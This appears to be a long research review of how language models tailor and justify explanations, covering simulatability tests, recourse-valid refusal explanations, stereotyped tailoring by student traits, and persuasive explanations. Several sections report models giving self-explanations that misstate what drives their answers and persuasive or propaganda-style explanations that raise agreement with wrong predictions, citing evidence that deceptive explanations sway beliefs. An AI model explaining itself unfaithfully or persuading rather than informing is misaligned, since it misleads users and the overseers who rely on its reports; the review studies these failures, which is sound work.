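To decide when to explain, the teacher first sees a few examples of how the student answered with and without help. It then plays the student twice on each new question, once with the kind of explanation the student would write and once with its own. Each time, it estimates the student's confidence in the right answer. The expected utility of explaining is

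U = c(with help) − c(without help)

If the teacher predicts that its explanation will raise the student's confidence from 0.40 to 0.80 on one question and from 0.90 to 0.95 on another, the utilities are 0.40 and 0.05. With a budget of one explanation, the teacher would use it on the first question.

This method raised the student's accuracy by up to 7 points when the teacher explained only 20 percent of the questions. Accuracy peaked at 71 percent when the teacher explained 40 percent, then fell to 63 percent as it explained the rest, presumably because the teacher was wrong about some questions that the student would have got right. When the student reported its real confidence instead of leaving the teacher to guess, accuracy reached 81 percent, so the teacher's understanding of the student was far from complete.

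The teacher also had an unusual advantage, because it used the correct answers to calculate the utilities. A teacher with the answer key can avoid questions on which its own explanation supports a wrong answer, even if it has no information about the student. When the teacher used its own answers instead, the gain at a 20 percent budget was only up to 2 points. The gain was up to 5 points when a much stronger teacher, LLaMA-65B, taught LLaMA-7B. That result was statistically significant, but the teacher might have succeeded just by identifying questions that are hard for any small model.

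Saha and colleagues tested separately whether the teacher could adapt its explanations to a particular student. They gave one version of the teacher examples of human explanations that had corrected this student's wrong answers, and gave another version random human explanations. At a 20 percent budget, the first version raised the student's accuracy by 2 points more than the second. With the LLaMA models the difference was 2.4 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Saha and colleagues claim in the paper's subtitle that explanations improve students "via personalization", but acknowledge in the text that this effect may be small. The gain may not come from personalization either, since explanations that helped one student might be better for every student. Giving the same explanations to a different student would help to settle this.

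The experiments provide better evidence that explanations can teach something lasting. LLaMA-65B explained ten examples over five rounds, and LLaMA-7B then answered new questions without help. Its accuracy rose from 55 percent to 61.6 percent with the explanations and to 59 percent with examples alone. All of these models are very old, and the personalization test in particular needs repeating with current ones.

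### Reasoning about what others believe

The teacher's guesses about the student are a simple case of theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe, want and know. Researchers have tested models for it with stories. In one, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", and Sam, who can't see inside, reads the label. GPT-3.5 and several other models correctly predicted that Sam would believe the bag contained chocolate. But when researchers made the bag transparent, models that had passed gave the same answer.

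In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) argue that researchers disagree about such results partly because they are asking different questions. Some ask whether a model gives the same answers as people, while others ask whether it reaches them by the same kind of computation. For example, a program that looks up products in a table gives the same answers as someone who can multiply, but only for pairs of numbers in the table. Its developers can raise its test scores by adding missing pairs, but the program will still be looking up products instead of calculating them.

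A model that adapts explanations to a reader's label could work like a lookup table, with one entry for children and another for nurses. Hu and colleagues favor tests that change the situation while keeping the underlying principle. A test of explanations might describe a reader for whom there is no familiar style of explanation, such as a retired pharmacist who remembers doses but has forgotten the biology.

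Failures are also hard to interpret. A model might get the transparent bag wrong because it doesn't work out what transparency implies, rather than because it can't reason about Sam. Similarly, a model that explains antibiotics badly to the retired pharmacist may not know enough about antibiotics. People also did worse on the altered stories, though not as badly as the models, so Hu and colleagues recommend giving people the same tests instead of assuming they would get everything right.

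The difference between matching answers and matching computations may not matter to a customer who gets a useful explanation. It matters more to someone who wants to know whether the model will explain things well to an unfamiliar reader, because a lookup table has no entry for that reader.

### A true reason and a second refusal

A model can also choose the wrong content when it has all the facts. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) describes a family applying for public housing in the United States. The family has net assets above $100,000 and owns a home it could live in. Under the rules, either fact is enough to refuse the application. Gemma-4-12B, an open model from Google, received the rules and the application and explained that "the net family assets exceed the permitted limit of $100,000". The reason is true, and the model cited the right regulation. But if the family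 brings its assets under the limit and applies again, it will be refused again because of the home.

Arunkumar calls an explanation of a refusal recourse-valid if changing the facts it cites could reverse the decision without the person changing their request. Such an explanation must therefore cite at least one fact from every independent reason for the refusal.

| Facts cited | Does a reason remain after the family changes them? | Recourse-valid? |
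|---|---|---|
| Assets | Yes, the home | No |
| Home | Yes, the assets | No |
| Assets and home | No | Yes |

The bankruptcy in Leake's example also had two independent causes, but naming one was enough for a politician who could change only the taxes. For the family, naming only one is useless. The exception is when all the reasons share a fact. In one set of rules, modeled on access to GitHub projects, all the reasons involved the user's role, so changing it could remove them all at once.

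Arunkumar turned seven sets of rules into programs that can check every possible change. Three sets cover American public housing, food assistance and student aid, and four cover access to computer systems. When a request was refused for several reasons, telling the person only one of them almost never gave them a way forward, except under the GitHub rules. Twenty models then explained refusals drawn from these rules. Another model extracted the facts each explanation cited, and the programs checked whether changing those facts could reverse the refusal. The table shows the share of explanations that were recourse-valid when requests had been refused for several reasons.

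| Models | Recourse-valid explanations |
|---|---|
| 11 open models with 8 to 21 billion parameters | 23–70% |
| 4 open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters | 44–97% |
| 4 of these open models with more reasoning before they answer | 89–99% |
| 5 leading commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | 92–99% |

The best models nearly always succeeded, but refusals with four or more independent reasons were harder. On these, the commercial models averaged 84 percent, and three of them shared the lowest score, 76 percent. With more time to reason, Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose to 93 percent and GPT-6 Luna to 88, but Claude Haiku 4.5 reached only 78.

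A model could write Gemma's explanation by imitating official letters, which often name a rule and cite a regulation. Working out what happens after the family reapplies requires applying the rules, so the improvement with extra reasoning is some evidence that the models do more than imitate. But the models may not have chosen their facts very well. The commercial models did at most 5 points better than a random selection of the same number of relevant facts. They seem to have succeeded mainly by listing most of the facts that mattered.

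The default prompt also asked for a note of two to four sentences for an audit log, and such a note might reasonably mention only one rule. Arunkumar therefore asked 13 of the models to write to the person who had made the request, at any length. Nine of the 11 small open models improved, and the average gain across all 11 was 14 points. Arunkumar then tested whether the change of audience or the extra length explained the gains on three of these models. Naming the person as the audience while keeping the length limit changed scores by −3 to 4 points. Removing the limit added another 10 to 25 points.

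Telling these three small models who would read the explanation therefore did little to make them include more useful content, as the imitation account predicts. Directly instructing models to name every rule behind the refusal worked better, raising scores by 14 to 61 points for all 14 open models that had scored below 90 percent.

A recourse-valid explanation can cite the right facts and still suggest the wrong change. When Arunkumar applied the changes that the 13 models suggested to applicants, the programs approved only 8 to 56 percent of the requests, depending on the model. Some applicants can't change the facts that count against them, and the study didn't measure whether models tell them so.

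Three model judges also rated a sample of the explanations from 1 to 5. One question was whether the reasons were true, and another was whether changing exactly the facts mentioned would get the request approved. The last two columns below show how often a judge would rate a randomly chosen valid explanation above a randomly chosen invalid one, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.50.

| Judge | Explanations rated 4 or 5 for true reasons | "Are the reasons true?" | "Would acting on it work?" |
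|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 |

The judges were right to approve of true reasons, but asking them whether the reasons were true couldn't show whether the family would get a house. When asked about the outcome, two of the judges spotted most of the failures. The third did much worse, which Arunkumar could tell only because the programs had already worked out the right answers.

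### Predicting a model's other answers

In the housing case, the rules made the decision and the model only explained it. When a model gives an explanation of its own answer, nobody has a list of the real reasons to check it against. Researchers can instead test whether the explanation helps someone predict what the model will say next.

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) use the term "counterfactual simulatability" for how well an explanation lets someone predict the model's answers to changed inputs. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly and gives the explanation that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that they can't, its explanation was misleading about how it answers such questions.

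The researchers use two measures. Precision is the share of the reader's predictions that turn out to be right, and generality is how varied the questions are that the explanation lets the reader predict:

precision = correct predictions / questions the reader can predict

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of those questions

Suppose the follow-up questions ask whether sparrows, penguins, ostriches and bats can fly. The explanation implies nothing about bats, which aren't birds, so that question doesn't count. The reader predicts "yes" for the other three, but the model answers "yes" only for sparrows, so precision is 1/3.

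For generality, one of the paper's similarity measures divides the number of words two questions share by the number of different words in the pair, ignoring common words like "can". "Can sparrows fly?" and "Can penguins fly?" share one word out of three, as do the other pairs, so generality is 1 − 1/3, or 2/3. An explanation that applied only to eagles would cover a narrower range of questions but might be more precise.

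Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same kind of yes-or-no questions that Saha and colleagues used. People correctly predicted GPT-3.5's answers about 77 percent of the time and GPT-4's 81 to 84 percent of the time. On a second task, choosing the better of two replies to a post, GPT-4 made the predictions instead of people. Its predictions were right about 86 percent of the time for GPT-3.5 and 92 percent for GPT-4, but it may have predicted its own answers well partly because it would have made the same choices anyway.

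### Why a good-looking explanation may not help

People's ratings of how plausible an explanation was barely correlated with its precision (0.01). Noisy ratings can't fully explain this, since different people's ratings correlated at 0.39 with each other.

Readers can judge an explanation's plausibility from its text alone. GPT-4 wrote that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people don't commonly eat pork. This explanation is coherent, and its background facts are true. But when the researchers asked whether it was hard to find pork belly in Casablanca, GPT-4 answered no, which readers could not have predicted from the first explanation. Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore make the explanations more convincing without making the model more predictable.

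In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers with and without its explanations, a comparison the earlier study lacked. With the explanations, accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. People's average confidence in their predictions rose substantially, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

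One participant saw GPT-4 compare mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and inferred that it would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of a persuasive detail that didn't determine the model's next answer. Model judges gained more from the explanations than people did, by about 30 percentage points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one. Studies that use only model judges could therefore overestimate how much an explanation would help a person.

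The same researchers compared kinds of explanation in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026). Three small open models answered questions about a passage, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to other questions about it. Explanations that the models wrote after answering improved GPT-5 mini's accuracy by 3 to 4 points, while step-by-step reasoning written before the answer improved it by 18 to 24. Llama 3's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24 points, but it also improved predictions of the other two models' answers by 18 points on average. Most of the benefit apparently came from information about the passage, and a smaller part from information about Llama 3.

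Fluency didn't help much either. Quoting the sentence that had most influenced the answer improved predictions by 10 to 17 points. When another model rewrote the selected evidence in smoother prose, the gain was only about 2 points.

### Do newer models explain themselves better?

The most encouraging results come from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, who tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models made yes-or-no judgments about short descriptions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained them. Five other models then predicted the answers for similar cases. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanations delivered:

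gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70 to 79 percent, the gain is 9 of the 30 points left to gain, or 30 percent. The actual gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent. A model's own explanation also helped more than an explanation from another model that had given the same answer, even if the other model was stronger. This suggests that the explanations contain some information about the model itself, as well as about heart disease.

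But for 5 to 15 percent of the explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors got the next answer wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

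A single changed answer doesn't prove that an explanation was false, because models can answer the same question differently each time. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of faithfulness should allow for this variation, but Mayne and colleagues collected only one answer per question. Repeating the dilemma many times would show whether GPT-5.2 swerves more often to save women.

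The good results may also be limited to simple decisions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations of mistakes and unusual behavior in response to open-ended prompts. Explanations from two Qwen models, one of them very large, did not help five predictors. Training the models further to explain themselves didn't consistently help, and the trained models often made confident, specific, but wrong claims about what would change their behavior.

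Model predictors can often do the task without the explanation, which is a weakness of using them. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the output of text classifiers, such as programs that identify someone's profession from a biography. They chose examples so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, which meant that a predictor that always gave the correct answer would match it 50 percent of the time. Given only a description of the task and the category names, the predictors matched the classifiers more than 70 percent of the time on several datasets. The predictors must therefore have made many of the same mistakes as the classifiers without seeing any explanation, and adding explanations made little difference.

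Replacing the category names with labels like "Class 1" removes this shortcut but creates another. The explanations that then scored best only identified "Class 1" as "surgeon", without explaining how the classifier recognizes surgeons.

Some of these tests compared different predictors, but none tailored an explanation to whoever was making the prediction. Tailoring matters because predictions depend on what the reader knows. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model whose explanation is that omnivores can use chopsticks. Someone who knows that pigs are omnivores can predict the model's answer about pigs, but a child may not be able to. An explanation adapted to the child would have to mention pigs or define "omnivore", and a prediction test with children could show whether it worked.

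### The features that experts use

Experts may instead want an explanation to cite evidence that they would use themselves. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) tests this on seven tasks in medicine, psychology and cosmology. In one, a model uses hospital records to predict whether a patient will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Two models might both correctly predict a high risk, but one mentions that the patient is 37 and looks distressed, while the other mentions a temperature of 102°F and a fast heart rate. A doctor would find the second explanation more relevant, because fever and a fast heart rate are standard warning signs, while being 37 does not raise the risk much.

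For each task, OpenAI's o3 drafted a list of criteria from published research, and experts corrected it. The experts left about 90 percent of the draft unchanged, so the lists may partly reflect what o3 found. GPT-5 mini then splits each explanation into separate claims and compares them with the criteria. A claim gets 1 point if it belongs to a group of claims that fully matches a criterion, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 otherwise. Claims with no basis in the patient's data also get 0. The explanation's score is the average of its claims' points.

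Suppose an explanation makes four claims, about temperature, heart rate, the age of 37 and distress, but distress is not in the record. If the first two claims together fully match a criterion, the score is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4, or 0.5. Leaving out the last two claims would raise it to 1.

Havaldar and colleagues tested six models in January 2026. With a simple prompt, scores ranged from 0.87 to 0.92 for identifying emotions in Reddit comments and from 0.36 to 0.56 for sepsis. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest on sepsis, while the larger Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 0.38. Asking models to reason step by step didn't consistently help.

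The scores also weren't consistently related to whether the models' answers were right. A model can therefore predict sepsis correctly and give reasons that a doctor would ignore, or give a doctor's reasons for a wrong prediction. One would expect the second case from a model that has learned to write like a doctor but not to diagnose as well as one. But it could also happen to a good doctor, since not every patient with a fever and a fast heart rate develops sepsis.

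A high score shows that the explanation mentions what experts look for, but not that the model used it. If an explanation cites a patient's fever, for example, researchers could change the temperature in the record to normal, leave everything else the same and ask again. If the predicted risk doesn't change, the explanation probably included the fever to suit the doctor rather than because it affected the prediction.

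## Stereotypes and persuasion in tailored explanations

When GPT-4o explained exchange rates to a "low-income" student, it described two friends trading apples and oranges. For a "high-income" student, it assumed a background that might involve international business or investments. GPT-4o adapted both explanations to the reader, but the prompts contained no information about what either student knew about money.

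These examples come from *LLMs are Biased Teachers* (Weissburg, Anand and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether nine models treat students differently because of a single trait. The main experiments used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B, all now several generations old.

### Choosing a level from one trait

The prompt gives the model the role of a teacher and describes the student with one of 27 traits, such as "female", "Christian" or "physically disabled". The traits cover race and ethnicity, sex and gender, disability, religion, national origin, and income.

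In the ranking task, the model sees several existing explanations of a subject at different levels and picks one for the student. Some come from the five-level videos that Wachsmuth and Alshomary analyzed, others from a site that publishes each news story at three levels for learners of English. In a variation, the model plays the student and picks an explanation for itself. In the generation task, the model writes its own explanation of one of 207 subjects, and the researchers average the results of three readability formulas to get its grade level.

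In the ranking task, the difficulty of the texts the models chose depended on the student's trait in every category, and it made little difference whether the model played the teacher or the student. But the models didn't follow stereotypes consistently. When GPT-4o picked news articles, it gave female students easier ones than male students, in line with a common stereotype, but it gave disabled students harder ones than others. When it wrote its own explanations, it gave disabled students easier texts. Weissburg and colleagues consider shifts in either direction harmful, because students learn less from material that is too hard or too easy.

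The ranking results are hard to interpret. Many models picked surprisingly easy texts for students described as "expert" or "high-income". When GPT-4o was asked why, its answer was that advanced students are best suited to high-level explanations. "High-level" may have meant a broad overview here, so an easy text doesn't necessarily reflect a low estimate of the student's ability. In the generation task, the texts matched the reader more closely, averaging about grade 7 for a "child" and about grade 20 for an "expert".

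The prompt also pushes models towards stereotypes, because they must estimate the student's abilities knowing only a trait. Refusing to choose seems reasonable, but Llama 3.1 405B did so more than 90 percent of the time for students described as "black" or "native american" and less than 20 percent of the time for everyone else.

### Scores that hide the size of a difference

Weissburg and colleagues summarize the results with two scores. If F(s) is the average level that a model gives students with trait s, they first calculate

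Z(s) = (F(s) − average F in the category) / standard deviation of F in the category

Mean absolute bias is the average absolute value of Z. Maximum difference bias is the highest Z in the category minus the lowest. Income had the highest mean absolute bias, while income and disability had the highest maximum difference bias. Both scores were lowest for sex and gender and for race and ethnicity.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes categories comparable, but it also removes the size of the difference. Suppose a category has only two traits, and a model gives one group of students an average level of 3.00 and the other 3.02. The average is 3.01 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the Z values are −1 and 1. Mean absolute bias is 1 and maximum difference bias is 2. If the averages were 2 and 4, both scores would be the same, even though the two groups would get very different lessons.

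The same problem affects a replication with newer models. In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) repeated the ranking task with 928 items and eight models. They described students as male or female and as Western, Arab or Asian, so they didn't retest income or disability, where the original scores were highest. The table shows maximum difference bias for five of the models.

| Model | Gender, as teacher | Region, as teacher | Gender, as student | Region, as student |
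|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.85 | 1.90 | 0.35 | 2.30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.14 | 1.61 | 0.00 | 2.02 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.14 | 2.34 | 1.66 | 1.26 |
| o4-mini | 0.97 | 2.06 | 0.71 | 2.04 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.10 | 2.17 | 1.20 | 1.75 |

When a model's score for gender is low, its score for region tends to be high, probably because of how the scores are calculated. The numbers are consistent with dividing by the spread among a model's six averages, one for each combination of gender and region. If gender accounts for little of that spread, region must account for most of the rest, even if all six averages are nearly identical. The table therefore indicates which trait had more effect on each model's explanations, but it can't show that one model is more biased than another. It also can't show which students got the harder explanations, because the highest value minus the lowest is never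 negative.

In *Compounding Disadvantage*, Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) report differences in school grades, which are easier to interpret. They gave four models, including GPT-4o and the open model gpt-oss-20b, descriptions of Indian and American students that combined several traits. Income had a significant effect in every model, with effect sizes from 0.21 to 0.81. The gap between the most privileged and most marginalized students reached 2.55 grades.

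The most troubling gap was among students at the Indian Institutes of Technology, a group of engineering colleges. Those from poor families or disadvantaged castes got explanations about 0.9 grades simpler than their privileged classmates. All of these students had passed one of the hardest entrance exams in the world, so family income should have made little difference to an explanation of mathematics.

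For Indian students, the largest effect came from whether they had been taught in English. This effect is harder to judge, because a student who learned calculus in Hindi may well prefer simpler English without needing simpler calculus. Readability formulas don't show whether a model simplified the language or the mathematics.

*EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models teach a student differently depending on how the student is described. Llama 3.1 8B played the student with the same instructions every time, while five tutor models received different descriptions of that student. A model judge scored whether the tutors recognized mistakes, broke problems into steps and avoided giving away the answer. Descriptions of the student's first language or immigration background produced larger gaps in scores than gender or family income did. The smallest tutor was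 the most consistent, and the four more capable ones all had wide gaps.

In the main experiment, the simulated student showed no language difficulty, so the tutors were responding to the description rather than to anything the student wrote. But some of the gaps are probably due to chance. Zhao and colleagues counted a gap as unfair if its 95 percent confidence interval excluded zero. They made hundreds of comparisons, and about one in twenty would meet that criterion even if the tutors treated everyone alike.

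### Patients with the same diagnosis

Language models adapt more sensibly when they explain medical diagnoses. In *The Biased Oracle*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 to play a physician giving a patient a diagnosis, such as obesity or pancreatic cancer. Their 156 prompts varied the patient's age, gender, education and region (European, African or Asian).

Both models wrote harder texts for more educated patients. Claude's average Flesch-Kincaid grade rose from 6.8 for patients with a high-school education or less to 12.1 for patients with a medical degree, and GPT-4o's rose from 8.3 to 11.2. Gender and region made little difference. Age may explain some of the effect of education, because the least educated group included children of 8 and 12.

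The texts averaged about grade 9 to 13 across all patients, depending on the readability formula. Yao and colleagues call this too complex, since health organizations recommend grades 6 to 8 for the public. But the averages include texts for people with medical degrees, who can easily read at a grade 12 level. By the Flesch-Kincaid formula, Claude's texts for the least educated patients were within the recommended range and GPT-4o's were slightly above it.

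The two models also rated each text from 1 to 3 for empathy. Ratings for understanding the patient's perspective were high for every group, but ratings for sharing the patient's feelings varied more. These were lowest for heart disease in most comparisons and usually highest for Alzheimer's disease. Claude's texts for people with medical degrees scored about half a point lower than its texts for the least educated group, whichever model did the rating. For GPT-4o's texts, the gap was 0.30 points when GPT-4o rated them and an insignificant 0.08 when Claude did. An explanation for a doctor can reasonably skip basic definitions, but a doctor who has just been diagnosed with pancreatic cancer may need as much comfort as any other patient.

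The choice of judge affected these ratings, as the averages for shared feelings show.

| Texts written by | Rated by GPT-4o | Rated by Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.68 | 2.34 |
| Claude 3.7 | 2.35 | 2.08 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o inflates its ratings of its own texts and that Claude deflates its own. The table supports a simpler reading. Both models rated GPT-4o's texts higher, and GPT-4o's ratings were higher than Claude's for both sets, by 0.34 points for GPT-4o's texts and about 0.26 for Claude's. Favoritism could explain only the small difference between those two gaps, about 0.08 points.

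Four members of the research team also rated some of GPT-4o's texts. They found less shared feeling in the texts for African women than in those for European women (p = 0.029), while neither model judge's ratings differed significantly between the two groups. The texts may contain a bias that the models' ratings did not show. But the comparison used only about ten texts per group, and the human raters could see which patient each text was for, so their own expectations may have affected the result.

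### When a group label is useful

A label is useful if it helps to predict what a reader knows. Suppose that r is the correlation between a label and people's knowledge of a subject. Guessing from the label, instead of assuming that everyone has average knowledge, multiplies the typical error by

√(1 − r²)

The error falls by 56 percent if r is 0.9, as it might be for a medical degree and knowledge of anatomy, but by only 5 percent if r is 0.3. A trait like income might therefore correlate with knowledge of exchange rates and still be almost useless for deciding what to tell one student.

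Even a good label for a reader is much less useful once there is direct evidence about them. A student's essay shows how well they write in English, so a teacher has little need to guess from their first language. Yet *Marked Pedagogies* (2026) found that when a student was labelled as still learning English, models' feedback focused on grammar, spelling and form and gave less attention to argument and reasoning. A student who wanted to improve their argument would therefore get less help.

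Some labels are useful for reasons unrelated to what the reader knows. A blind reader, for example, needs a description of a diagram. Weissburg and colleagues point out that students, especially those from marginalized groups, do better with teachers they can relate to, so some personal references may help. They consider the line between accommodation and stereotyping unsettled. Their examples suggest that a reference's relevance to the subject should matter a lot. GPT-4o told a Christian student that plumbing is a way to look after the resources God has provided, which is unlikely to help the student learn plumbing.

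Instead of relying on a stereotype, a model can ask the reader what they know. A tutor could find out with one question whether a student has ever exchanged money abroad, without needing to know their income. Asking isn't enough by itself, and the model also has to use the answer well. Fichtel and colleagues found that telling a model to check people's understanding didn't significantly improve their test results.

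Some questions intrude on readers' privacy more than others. The kidney chatbot could give useful advice about bananas only because patients let it use their blood test results. Asking whether they know what potassium does is much less intrusive, though months of stored answers could still reveal an illness. A service can reduce this risk by asking only questions that would change the explanation and deleting the answers afterwards. It can also offer a short and a detailed version and let the reader choose, which requires no personal information.

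Weissburg and colleagues cite research showing that models can infer traits from names, school locations and writing, so not asking readers about their background doesn't guarantee their privacy. A reader who never mentions their background may still get an explanation based on a guess about it, with no chance to correct the guess.

### Explaining in order to convince

A model that has detailed information about its reader could use it to help them understand or to get them to agree. The two can be hard to tell apart because people often agree with explanations they understand.

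In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of convincing explanations on people's decisions. They didn't tailor the explanations to individual readers. GPT-4o predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than $108,000 a year, and it was right about 67 to 76 percent of the time. The 320 participants each made 20 such decisions, and after each one they rated their confidence and learned whether they were right.

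Some participants saw only the prediction. Others also saw a neutral explanation, one in "a persuasive style", or one in "a propaganda and logical fallacies style". One student's parents had both finished high school but gone no further. The persuasive explanation described this as a disadvantage the student was overcoming, while the propaganda version cited it as evidence of "a family background that values education". GPT-4o used the same fact in opposite ways to support the same prediction, so a reader can't conclude much from how well the facts seem to fit the prediction.

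The explanations did not significantly change how often participants were right (p = 0.44), although the researchers had expected accuracy to fall as the texts became more persuasive. Participants followed the model's predictions significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. The increase with the persuasive explanation was not quite significant, and its propaganda seems to have alienated some participants. Participants also took longer to decide after reading the persuasive explanation.

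People can follow a mostly accurate model more often without becoming more accurate if they also follow more of its mistakes. With two possible answers, the change in accuracy is

p × a − (1 − p) × b

where p is the share of predictions that are right, a is the increase in how often people follow right predictions, and b is the increase for wrong ones. If the model is right 70 percent of the time, following 3 points more of its right predictions and 7 points more of its wrong ones leaves accuracy unchanged, because 0.7 × 3 and 0.3 × 7 are both 2.1.

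Participants who saw only the prediction seemed better at telling right predictions from wrong ones than those who also saw an explanation. Explanations led participants to agree with the model more often, but much of the added agreement was with wrong predictions. Marusich and colleagues present this as an exploratory finding, so it needs to be confirmed in another experiment. About 30 percent of participants did better than the model when they saw the prediction alone or with a neutral explanation, compared with about 23 percent for the other two explanation styles, but this difference was not significant.

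GPT-4o's explanations argued for its own predictions, some of which were wrong, but they weren't deliberately deceptive. Deliberate deception may be more effective. Marusich and colleagues cite an experiment by Danry and colleagues (2025) in which deceptive explanations from language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. Newer models can probably write persuasive explanations at least as well as GPT-4o. When Marusich and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, automatic measures of persuasive language followed a similar pattern, though no participants read those texts.

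### Why approval can't reveal the problem

Readers who can't spot a mistake have no reason to rate an explanation for a wrong answer lower than one for a right answer. Zhu and colleagues' convincingness score has the same weakness, because a persuasive case for a wrong answer would raise the testing model's confidence in that answer. Their experiments used only correct answers, so they couldn't reveal this weakness.

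A better test would have a model explain both the right and the wrong answer to the same question and show each explanation to different readers. If the two explanations get similar ratings, the ratings don't show which answer is right. Researchers should also record how often readers accept each answer, and compare these rates with those of readers who saw the answers without explanations. A good explanation widens the gap between the two acceptance rates, while one that is merely convincing raises both. In the example above, if people had originally followed 90 percent of right predictions and 60 percent of wrong ones, the gap would have shrunk from 30 points to 26, even though accuracy stayed the same. Confidence ratings also help, since people should be less confident when they are wrong.

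Satisfaction ratings are no better at revealing stereotypes. The low-income student who reads about apples and oranges never sees the explanation written for the high-income student, and may find their own perfectly clear. The audits of teaching changed only the student's label, which can reveal that a model treats students differently, but they can't show who is worse off because none of them tested real students. Researchers could randomly give low-income students one explanation or the other and then test them on currency conversion. If those who read the version about international business do better, the explanation GPT-4o tailored to low-income students was less useful to them.
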